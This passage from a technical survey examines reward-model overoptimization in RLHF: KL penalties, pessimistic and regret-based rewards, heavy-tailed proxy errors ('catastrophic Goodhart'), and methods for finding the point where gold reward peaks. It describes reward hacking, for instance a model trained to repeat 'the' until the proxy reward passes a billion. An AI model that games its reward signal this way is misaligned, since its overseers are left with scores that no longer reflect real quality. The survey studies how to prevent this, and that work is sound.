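Removing the penalty ruined the model trained on the ordinary proxy and improved the one trained on the pessimistic reward. The model in the last row moved ten times as far from the reference as either penalized model and still did well, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. Using both protections was worse than using either alone, which fits the earlier worry that a designer who both discounts the reward and weakens the optimization may count the same errors twice.

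The summarization scores of 40.8% and 40.2% are too close to show that correction beats a penalty. The evidence was stronger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The model trained on the pessimistic reward scored 98.3, against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty on the ordinary reward and 95.0 for the best other method. The same model produced both the preference labels and the scores for this task, so the scores measured the true goal exactly.

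The pessimistic reward has its own strength setting, the weight on lowering scores relative to the weight on predicting preferences. Xu and colleagues set it to 0.1, following earlier work. Too low a weight would leave overrated answers with high scores, and too high a weight would also lower the scores of good answers. The designer still has to choose a strength, but the choice moves from the optimizer to the reward model, where preference data can inform it.

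### Hedging against regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the most explicit case against the KL penalty. They argue that it only shrinks the region over which a wrong proxy is maximized. They call KL regularization "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the proxy.

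Their alternative assumes an adversary can change the rewards of the answers to a prompt by a total of up to δ points. A standard robust method picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues instead minimize the worst-case regret, the gap between what the policy earns and what the best policy would have earned under the same changed rewards. With the proxy scores of 3 for A and 2 for B and δ = 2, always answering A risks a regret of 1, because the adversary could raise B to 4. Answering A 75% of the time lowers the worst-case regret to 0.75, the smallest possible. The standard method would choose A and B equally often.

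This hedge is closer to lowering β than the criticism of KL penalties suggests. When δ is large and there are n possible answers, the optimal policy gives answer i a probability of

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\delta}$$

where r̄ is the average score. For small β and a uniform base distribution, the KL-penalized optimum is approximately 1/n + β(rᵢ − r̄)/n, which is the same expression with β = n/δ. At δ = 10, the regret method gives A a probability of 0.55, and so does the KL formula at β = 0.2. The method treats all scores as equally open to change, so it never gives B more than half the probability. Wang and colleagues prove that their method earns at least as much true value as the standard robust method when the proxy ranks all answers correctly, and in the two-answer example it doesn't.

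For language models, they turn the theory into a bonus for sampled answers that have a high score but a low current probability. The budget δ grows with the model's KL divergence from its starting point, so the divergence still controls the amount of hedging. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on a proxy that agreed with the gold reward, a separate and larger reward model, on 85.7% of pairs. They ran each method five times, and the table gives each method's highest average gold reward, measured as the improvement over the starting model.

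| Training method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble average minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The regret method did best, but none of the runs used a KL penalty, so the experiment does not test whether a KL penalty is inferior. Wang and colleagues also searched over settings for their own method, while they fixed the weight of the ensemble's variance penalty at 1. Both pessimistic methods did worse than ordinary training on the uncorrected proxy, which is a reason for caution about pessimism, although the ensemble consisted of different, small reward models that may have been weaker than the single proxy.

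Peak values also don't show any later decline. Wang and colleagues observe that all the methods can deteriorate after moving too far from the starting model. Avoiding this requires stopping training in time, which is another way of limiting optimization, and finding the peak requires the gold reward.

### The corrected belief is also a proxy

The theorem that favours full optimization assumes that the designer's beliefs are correct. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski questions whether anyone can meet this assumption. He asks why it would be safe to optimize a weighted average of several approximately correct value functions if it is dangerous to optimize one, since the average is also only approximately correct. The average may withstand more optimization before it breaks down, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

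Uncertainty encourages some hedging, but maximizing expected value can still select a plan that scores very badly under one hypothesis if it scores well under the others. Suppose a designer has three hypotheses about what people value, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A risky plan scores 10 under the first two and −10 under the third, so its expected value is 6. A safe plan scores 5 under all three. The risky plan has the higher expected value, but it is a disaster if the third hypothesis is true. Demski estimates that, without further assumptions, the true value function needs a probability above one half to be sure of influencing the outcome.

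Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal to defeat Goodhart's law with uncertainty prompted the essay, replied that this threshold applies only if value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If losing a key feature is very bad, the true hypothesis assigns a large loss to plans that sacrifice it, and that loss lowers the average even if the hypothesis has only a modest probability. A designer who knows that value has this shape can build that knowledge into the beliefs. Armstrong agreed that the true value function has to be among the hypotheses. The guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove for PET similarly requires the set of possible reward models to contain the true reward.

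Demski also distinguishes Bayesian updating from calibration. If answers estimated above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner lowers those estimates, whereas a Bayesian with a wrong prior may keep making the same mistake. But calibration requires experience with similar cases, so it offers little protection against the extreme answers that hard optimization leads to, which the learner has rarely seen.

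In the two-answer example, suppose the designer believes that A's error variance is 0.25 when it is really 4. The corrected score for A becomes 2.4, against 1.6 for B, so full optimization picks A, which is worth 0.6. Any estimate of A's error variance below about 0.9 leads to the same mistake. The designer could add a probability distribution over error variances, but that distribution could also be wrong. Maximizing expected value under an estimated belief is still optimizing a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to the corrected score too.

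Softness can then help. With β = 1 on the mistaken scores, A gets a probability of 0.69 and the average true value rises by 0.31, from 0.6 to 0.91. If the designer's beliefs had been right, β = 1 would have lowered the average by 0.27, from 1.6 to 1.33. For these two answers, softness raises the expected true value only if the chance of the mistake is above about 46%, and a designer who thought it that likely would have reason to revise the estimate. This comparison changes when the optimizer searches many answers. If the designer has misjudged one answer in a hundred, a search through 100 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one misjudged answer, and those with inflated scores tend to rank highest. If errors can be extremely large, even a small positive β may not be safe.

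Demski's argument shows that representing uncertainty about value does not by itself make unlimited optimization safe. He says the case for maximizing expected value is unclear, not that maximizing it is wrong. He mentions alternatives such as maximizing a weighted product of the value functions, which would never reduce one of them to zero for the sake of the others. He finds quantilizers appealing because they allow stronger optimization as certainty about value increases. That supports making β depend on how reliable the corrected score is, but it does not determine what β should be or show that a KL penalty is the right way to soften optimization.

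The argument also doesn't favour lowering β on the raw proxy over correcting the proxy. In the example, even the designer's badly mistaken correction lowers A's probability at β = 1 from 0.73 to 0.69. A correction can do harm if it goes in the wrong direction. A designer who swapped the two error variances would score A at 2.4 and B at 0.4, which would raise A's probability at β = 1 to 0.88. The case for correcting therefore depends on whether the designer has real information about which scores are unreliable. A designer who knows only that the proxy is imperfect somewhere has no basis for a correction, and limiting optimization may be the only option left.

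## Rare large errors, where no positive exponent is safe

An analyst who lowers η and a designer who lowers β both multiply possible errors by a smaller number t inside an exponential. Whether that helps depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If errors above x have probability of about e^(−λx), the average of e^(tx) over the errors is finite when t is below λ. If that probability instead follows a power law, such as x^(−3), e^(tx) eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks for every positive t, so the average is infinite. A distribution is light-tailed if the average is finite for some positive t, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every positive t.

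### The central condition

Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, work out how small η has to be for general Bayesian updating to find the best parameter quickly. Their simplest requirement is the central condition, which *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) had introduced. It compares every parameter θ with the best one, θ̃, on an observation z from the true process:

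$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[e^{\,\eta\,(\ell(\tilde\theta, z) - \ell(\theta, z))}\Big] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The difference in the exponent is the lead of θ over θ̃ on that observation. The lead is negative on average but can be positive by chance. If the condition holds, the probability that θ leads by A or more is at most e^(−ηA). Leads on independent observations add, so their exponentials multiply, and the same bound applies to the total lead after any number of observations.

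If the model is correct and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, η = 1 always satisfies the condition, because the average likelihood ratio is one. If the model is wrong, the condition is the requirement introduced earlier that each reweighted density integrate to at most one.

Take the normal model with assumed variance 1 and let the true mean be 0. The lead of θ on an observation y is θy − θ²/2. If the noise is normal with variance s², the average works out to

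$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,\theta^2\,(\eta s^2 - 1)\Big)$$

which is at most 1 exactly when η ≤ 1/s². For s² = 4 and θ = 1, the average is 4.5 at η = 1 and exactly 1 at η = 1/4, the exponent that also gave correct coverage. In an extreme case that Grünwald and Mehta describe, the model is a Poisson distribution and every observation is 4, so a larger η only makes the posterior settle faster.

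The condition also holds for small η on the regression data of Grünwald and van Ommen, where easy points caused the trouble, not outliers. It holds up to η = 1/2 when the noise variance is fixed at its best value.

### Noise with a power-law tail

Let the noise follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped distribution with variance 3 and a density of about 3.3/y⁴ far from the centre. Take θ = 1 and a small η of 0.1. At y = 100, the density is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and the exponential factor is about 21,000, so their product is below 0.001. At y = 500, the density is only 5 × 10⁻¹¹, but the factor is about 5 × 10²¹. The average of the factor is infinite, and a smaller positive η only moves the start of the growth to a larger y.

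A posterior can still work when the central condition fails. With a flat prior, the posterior in this example is centred at the sample mean, so it settles on the right answer at any fixed η, and η = 1/3 gives it the right spread. But the exponential guarantee against unlucky samples no longer holds. In a sample of 50, a single reading of 100 moves the estimate by 2, and under ordinary Bayes that reading counts as evidence of e^99.5 to 1 for θ = 1 over θ = 0.

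Grünwald and Mehta also prove guarantees under weaker conditions, using an η that shrinks as the number of observations n grows. An η proportional to 1/√n is enough under mild assumptions, mainly that the squared loss of the best parameter has a finite average. With η = 1/√n, 10,000 observations get the weight of 100 and a million get the weight of 1,000. The effective sample size keeps growing, whereas Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior keeps it below a fixed limit.

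When no positive exponent is safe, the excess loss for simple models falls roughly as 1/√n, compared with roughly 1/n under the central condition and a mild condition on the opposite tail. The bound also loosens tenfold when an analyst wants a tenfold smaller probability of failure, whereas under the central condition it can loosen only with the logarithm of that factor.

### An answer with a probability of one in a million

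In proxy optimization, suppose a language model gives one bad answer with probability one in a million, and the proxy scores it 20 and every other answer 0. Optimization multiplies the bad answer's odds by e^(20β). It becomes as likely as all other answers combined when 20β equals the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, so β is about 0.69. If the proxy scores it 40 instead, this happens at a β of about 0.35.

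| β | Probability of the bad answer, score 20 | Probability of the bad answer, score 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 0.35 | 0.1% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 99.8% |
| 0.7 | 55% | nearly 100% |

The change is abrupt, so a designer who raises β in steps may see almost no bad answers at one step and almost only bad answers two steps later.

When there are many possible bad answers, the result of optimization depends on how their scores are distributed. Suppose a score exceeds r with probability e^(−λr) under the base distribution. Optimization changes this probability to e^(−(λ−β)r), and the average score becomes 1/(λ − β). For λ = 1, the average is 2 at β = 0.5, 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99, and no optimum exists at β = 1. If the scores follow a power law, no optimum exists at any positive β. A real language model has finitely many answers up to a given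 length, so an optimum always exists, but if the scores follow a power law over a wide enough range, that optimum puts most of its probability on the few highest-scoring answers.

### The inequality that both sides share

Let Δ(y) be the number of points by which the proxy overrates answer y. Tilt the base distribution p by e^(tΔ) for any positive t. The KL divergence from a policy ν to this tilted distribution cannot be negative, and writing it out as in the first section gives

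$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[\Delta] \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, p) + \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{t\Delta}\big]\Big)$$

The left side is the average overrating under the policy. If the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the best choice of t limits this average to τ√(2 KL), which is 1 point when the KL divergence is 2 and τ is 0.5. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the right side is infinite for every t and there is no limit.

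In the Bayesian version, parameters replace answers, the prior replaces p, and the total lead of θ over the best parameter after n observations replaces Δ. The central condition keeps the average of e^(η × lead) at or below one. With probability at least 1 − e^(−K), the logarithm in the inequality is then at most K, and the posterior's average lead over the best parameter is at most (KL + K)/η, or (KL + K)/(ηn) per observation. Grünwald and Mehta's guarantees start from a refined form of this step. Brekelmans and colleagues require their imagined adversary to keep the average of e^(βΔ) at or below one, which has the same form as the central condition.

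The parallel is a theorem up to this point, but the Bayesian average is taken over data and the proxy average over answers. An analyst with heavy-tailed noise can lower η gradually as data accumulate and still learn, because of the n in the denominator. A fixed proxy has no sample size, so the 1/√n schedule has no counterpart for β, and any advice on this point carries over from one side to the other only by analogy.

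### Catastrophic Goodhart

As of 2026, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback used a KL penalty toward a reference model to restrain optimization, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty cannot control heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy scores of the base model's answers are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

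The construction raises the total probability of all answers scoring above a threshold x to c/x, for a constant c. These answers then contribute at least c to the average score, however rare they were originally. For example, suppose scores above x have probability x^(−3) for x of at least 1, so the base average is 1.5, and take c = 10.

| Threshold x | Base probability above x | New probability above x | Average score | KL divergence |
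|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The last policy behaves like the base model 99.999% of the time, so if true value is light-tailed, its average true value is about the same. Its proxy reward is 11 times as high. If high scores were exponentially rare with λ = 1, reaching an average of 16.5 would take a KL divergence of 12.7. A small KL divergence therefore does not show that a policy is harmless, and Xu and colleagues found that a large one does not show that a policy is bad.

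The theorem does not require the errors to be independent of true value. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that average reward and KL divergence would both grow, which could still raise true value. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target. A policy can then raise its proxy reward by making rare bad answers more extreme, and stay at the target by giving up quality elsewhere.

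They also prove a reassuring result. If error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit. Independence is essential here. In their counterexample, true value is standard normal, and the proxy adds normal error with variance 4 only when true value lies between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. Yet nearly all very high proxy scores come from that middle range, so selecting for them never gets true value much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but higher values within the range are more likely to reach the threshold, so it should be 1.)

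### What tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

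This is moderate evidence that these two models are light-tailed, but it concerns their scores, and a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error without proving it. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. Sampling is also a weak test for rare large errors, because a sample of 16,000 texts has only a 1.6% chance of containing the one-in-a-million answer that takes over at β = 0.69.

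Kwa and colleagues had to create heavy tails themselves to see the failure happen. In one simulation, they drew up to 65,536 candidates, each with a true value and an independent error, and kept the one with the highest sum. With normal errors, the chosen candidate's true value rose steadily as the number of candidates grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually began to fall after between 100 and 1,000 candidates, and with an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never helped.

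They also trained Pythia 1B on a reward with an added heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", using an automatic adjustment that aimed to hold the KL divergence at 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the", then text made up mostly of "the", while the proxy reward passed a billion. They caution that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

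A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), likewise reports that common open-source reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and it creates heavy tails artificially. So there is good evidence that heavy tails would defeat a KL penalty, but not that current reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues do not take this as proof that the penalty works. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that true value falls when optimization goes too far. If the tails are light, the most likely explanation for this fall is that errors and true value are dependent.

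### What a very high score is worth

The tails also determine how a designer with correct beliefs should read a high score. A family called the generalized normal distribution makes this easy to calculate. Its density is proportional to

$$e^{-|x/a|^{k}}$$

where a sets the width and k sets the tails. It is the normal distribution at k = 2, the Laplace distribution at k = 1, and heavy-tailed for k below 1. Suppose true value is standard normal and the proxy adds an independent error with variance 1. The table gives the expected true value of an answer, given its score.

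| Proxy score | Normal error (k = 2) | Laplace error (k = 1) | Heavy-tailed error (k = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

With a normal error, a higher score always means a better answer. With a Laplace error, the expected value levels off at √2 as the score rises. With the heavy-tailed error, an answer that scores 100 is probably an ordinary answer with a very large error, and its expected value is lower than that of an answer that scores 3. When true value and error both come from this family with the same variance, the expected value stops growing only if the error has k at or below 1 and heavier tails than the true value.

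No positive β can produce the preference in the last column. A designer who knew the distribution would therefore have to correct the scores first, and would then favour answers with moderately high scores.

### Bounding the score, the ratio or the loss

Clipping the reward removes the infinite average. If no score can exceed 5, the one-in-a-million answer reaches even odds only at β = 2.8, no matter how much the scorer overrates it. Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping hides real differences above the limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where returns are heavy-tailed. Clipped rewards would give the agent no reason to account for rare large gains and losses, even though these matter a great deal.

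The limit has to apply to each answer's reward. If a designer applies a bounded function to the average reward instead, a few absurdly high scores can push the average to the top of the range, after which the policy can improve the objective only by moving closer to the base model. Clipping also does not fix common errors. If 1% of answers wrongly receive the top score of 5 and the rest score 0, those answers receive 60% of the probability at β = 1.

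A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives the one-in-a-million answer a probability of at most one in 10,000, however high its proxy score. The same limit applies to an excellent answer that is just as rare. Kwa and colleagues also prove a result about sampling only answers whose proxy score is above a threshold, which covers quantilizers. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the sampled answers returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. A strict quantilizer then stays within its bound on harm but gains almost no true value over the base model.

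A different divergence is a compromise between the KL penalty and a fixed cap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* studies penalties based on the Rényi divergence, which can weigh large probability ratios more heavily. At order 2 it is

$$\log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\left(\frac{\nu(y)}{p(y)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Across the three policies in the power-law example, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003, but this quantity rises from 9.2 to 11.5 and then 18.4. Limiting it also limits how far the average score can rise, provided the scores have finite variance under the base distribution.

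General Bayesian updating can use a loss that limits the influence of extreme observations. If the analyst in the example with t-distributed noise replaces squared error with absolute error, |y − θ|, the lead of θ = 1 over θ = 0 at y = 100 falls from 99.5 to 1. It stays at 1 for every larger y. The losses are still unbounded, but their differences are bounded, and the central condition involves only the differences. For θ near the best value, the condition now holds for η up to about 0.74, and for any bounded range of θ it holds for some positive η.

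This changes the quantity being estimated from the mean to the median. The two are equal when the noise is symmetric. For waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median is 0.69, and the posterior will settle there even with unlimited observations.

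## Choosing the strength of proxy optimization from evidence

An analyst can learn η from data because new observations come from the same process the analyst is studying. Designers could learn β similarly if they had equally direct evidence about true value, but proxy scores do not provide it. Grünwald and van Ommen got a good η from cross-validation only when they scored it by squared error, the loss they cared about. The corresponding rule for proxy optimization is to choose β by gold reward.

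### Where true value peaks

The three-answer example from the first section has base probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and proxy scores 0, 1 and 5. Suppose only the second answer is good, so the true values are 0, 1 and 0.

| β | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 0.27 | 1.67 |
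| 2 | 4.95 | 0.01 | 4.48 |

Expected true value peaks near β = 0.57, and by β = 1 it is lower than under the base distribution. The proxy reward rises all the way. Two derivatives, both taken under the optimized distribution, account for the difference:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{Var}(r), \qquad \frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[V] = \mathrm{Cov}(V, r)$$

The average proxy reward never falls as β increases, because its rate of change is a variance, so anyone who judges β by the proxy reward will pick the largest value available. True value rises only while the better answers, among those the optimized system currently gives, tend to score higher. A small increase in β moves probability towards answers that score above the current average. In the example, the second answer scores 1, so its probability rises until the average score reaches 1, at β = ln(17.5)/5, or about 0.57. A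 designer needs gold labels, meaning gold rewards for particular answers, to find such a point in practice.

### Gold reward against KL divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve for language models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which always preferred whichever of two answers it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, both with reinforcement learning (PPO) and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

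Gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gold reward from best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and falls back to the starting model's level at 16. Gao and his co-authors settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6. The formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The constant b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models could be optimized further before gold reward began to fall.

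Part of the gap between proxy and gold reward is the ordinary noise that the reliability k measures. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula for k and note that such noise can only slow the rise of gold reward, not make it fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

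They also varied the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward. It also made training settle earlier, so in this setting choosing β amounted to choosing when to stop. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings, and PPO already limits how far each step can move the model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

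### How much optimization the training data support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons helped, but Gao and colleagues had no formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

Their theory treats the comparisons as a limit on what anyone could know. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data carry no information about the rest. Suppose that true values are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. Nobody can then expect to beat the best relevant answer among those compared. The KL divergence K from the base sets a second limit, through the inequality that the previous section applied to errors. Together they give

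$$\text{gain in true value} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With p = 0.01, the data term limits the gain to at most 2.5σ from a thousand comparisons and 4.5σ from a million. Aouad and his co-authors therefore recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). If proxy scores are roughly normal with variance s², K is β²s²/2, so β should grow with the square root of log(pM). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then justify doubling β. Setting β this way resembles using a learning rate that depends on sample size. However, p is unknown, and the theorem gives only the order of growth.

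The theorem does not show that exceeding the budget does harm, because its proxy is the expected true value given the data, which is the fully corrected score from an earlier section. Optimizing that score harder never lowers the average true value, but ordinary reward models have no such guarantee.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and the exponential tilting that solves the KL-penalized problem, with a range of β values for the tilting. They recorded the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts.

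For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M. Tilting gave almost the same fit. Log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't distinguish the two logarithmic formulas, but the square root of log M fit better for the larger proxies.

Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at gold scores on the test prompts. Their results therefore show the gain available to someone who already knows the best setting. They do not show whether computing K from the formula would give a value near the peak.

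### Finding the peak with gold labels

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for finding the hacking threshold, the optimization strength beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. The paper studies methods that choose among a model's sampled answers without changing its weights.

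Besides best-of-n, they use soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λr). At λ = 0 the pick is uniform, and as λ grows it becomes best-of-n. They also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates. If the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson comes very close to exponential tilting, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher at the same average score. A designer can therefore imitate many values of β without training a new model for each.

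Their algorithm, HedgeTune, works in four steps.

1. Collect answers from the base model, each with a proxy score and a gold score.
2. Replace each proxy score by its percentile rank, a number from 0 to 1.
3. For a candidate strength, compute how fast expected gold reward changes as the strength increases.
4. Search for the strength at which that rate is zero.

For soft best-of-n, the rate in step 3 is the covariance between gold reward and rank among the n candidates, averaged over many draws. It is the sampled version of the derivative above.

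Exponential tilting at strength λ on the ranks from step 2 makes no answer more than λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) times as likely as under the base distribution, which is about ten times for λ = 10. The one-in-a-million answer of the previous section would have a probability of at most about one in 100,000, however high its raw score. This limit is similar to that of a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but using ranks discards information about how much better a top answer scores.

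In a toy example with a closed-form solution, the expected gold reward rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger. The proxy score x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the gold reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled to have a maximum of 1. The gold reward rises with x until x is about 0.92, then drops to zero at x = 1. Under best-of-n, the paper's formula gives an expected gold reward of 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12, 0.32 at n = 80 and 0.03 at n = 1,000.

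Khalaf et al. claim to prove that, for a broad family of methods and any bounded gold reward, expected gold reward either moves in one direction as the strength grows or turns exactly once. This is too strong, because expected gold reward can turn twice. Suppose the only good answers are those the proxy ranks between the top 10% and the top 1%, and those in the top 0.01%. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is then 0.09 at n = 1, 0.71 at n = 25, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000. The claim does hold if average gold reward turns at most once as proxy rank increases. Even then, the turning point can be a minimum, so anyone using the algorithm should check the gold reward on both sides of the strength it returns.

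They tested it in two settings. In the synthetic one, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the highest-scoring summaries, whose order it reversed. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at its best λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached about 50.

In the second setting, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a larger reward model, with and without wrong labels. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. True reward rose and fell more visibly when the proxy had less training data or when a quarter of its labels were wrong. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly flat as n grew. For some proxies, any optimization lowered the true reward, so the best λ was 0. For others,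 true reward stagnated or fell over small and moderate n and then suddenly rose. Khalaf and colleagues do not explain this pattern, and they note that their guarantee does not cover soft best-of-n.

### Penalties that change during training

Some methods adjust the penalty without gold labels. The oldest approach sets a target for the KL divergence and uses a controller to keep the divergence near it. *ClaHF* (2026), which applies this approach to text classification, raises the weight on the KL penalty when the model has moved further than the target and lowers it when the model has moved less. Unlike a fixed β, a target does not depend on the scale of the rewards, but someone still has to choose it. In the three-answer example, the right target is 0.24, which can't be worked out from the proxy scores.

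Another approach is to periodically replace the reference model with the current one, so the penalty restrains only the movement since the last reset. The exponential weights from each round multiply, so if training converges each time, two rounds at β are the same as one round at 2β from the original base. In the three-answer example, two rounds at β = 0.57 would lower the expected true value from 0.37 to 0.20. Without a better reward or new gold labels, resetting the reference only raises β.

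However, training does not always converge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that weakened the penalty in a way that should be equivalent in theory. The schedule did better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets. According to the paper, resets did better because each one keeps the model near a region where the reward model had already proved reliable.

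In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) combine resets with a KL penalty on only some images. They fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on proxies such as the accuracy of the text it draws. They compared each image's rank within the batch under the proxy with its average rank under two other reward models, and applied the penalty to the roughly 10% of images that the proxy rated highest relative to the other two models. This partly answers the objection that a single β treats reliable and unreliable scores alike.

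The table shows the proxy score after training on each of two tasks. It also shows the score from HPSv3, a learned model of human preferences between images, which none of these runs optimized. The weight multiplies the KL penalty, so a larger weight means a smaller β.

| Training | Drawn text: proxy | Drawn text: HPSv3 | Objects as described: proxy | Objects as described: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
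| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Fixed weight 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective weight 0.04, with resets | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective method kept the proxy gains of unpenalized training and lost much less image quality, but the plain fixed penalty produced the highest HPSv3 scores on both tasks. The last row also includes a bonus for varied images. Without that bonus, HPSv3 fell to 9.22 and 8.61, below the untrained model.

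He and colleagues had no gold reward and judged quality entirely by other proxies. Two of the metrics they call unseen are the reward models that decide which images to penalize, which favors the method on those metrics. Someone also still had to choose the weight of 0.04.

### Training runs without a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the regret method described earlier, point out that developers now train large models successfully without a KL penalty. They cite two papers from 2025. In one, Hu and colleagues improved a model's reasoning with ordinary PPO and rule-based rewards. In the other, Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from training on long chains of reasoning, and argued that a large divergence from the starting model needs no correction when it supports better reasoning.

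A rule that checks a final answer against the known solution is close to a gold reward for that task, so tying β to the proxy's reliability would also lead to very hard optimization there. The success of these runs is little evidence about learned models of human preference, for which Xu and colleagues found in PPO experiments that removing the penalty ruined the result.

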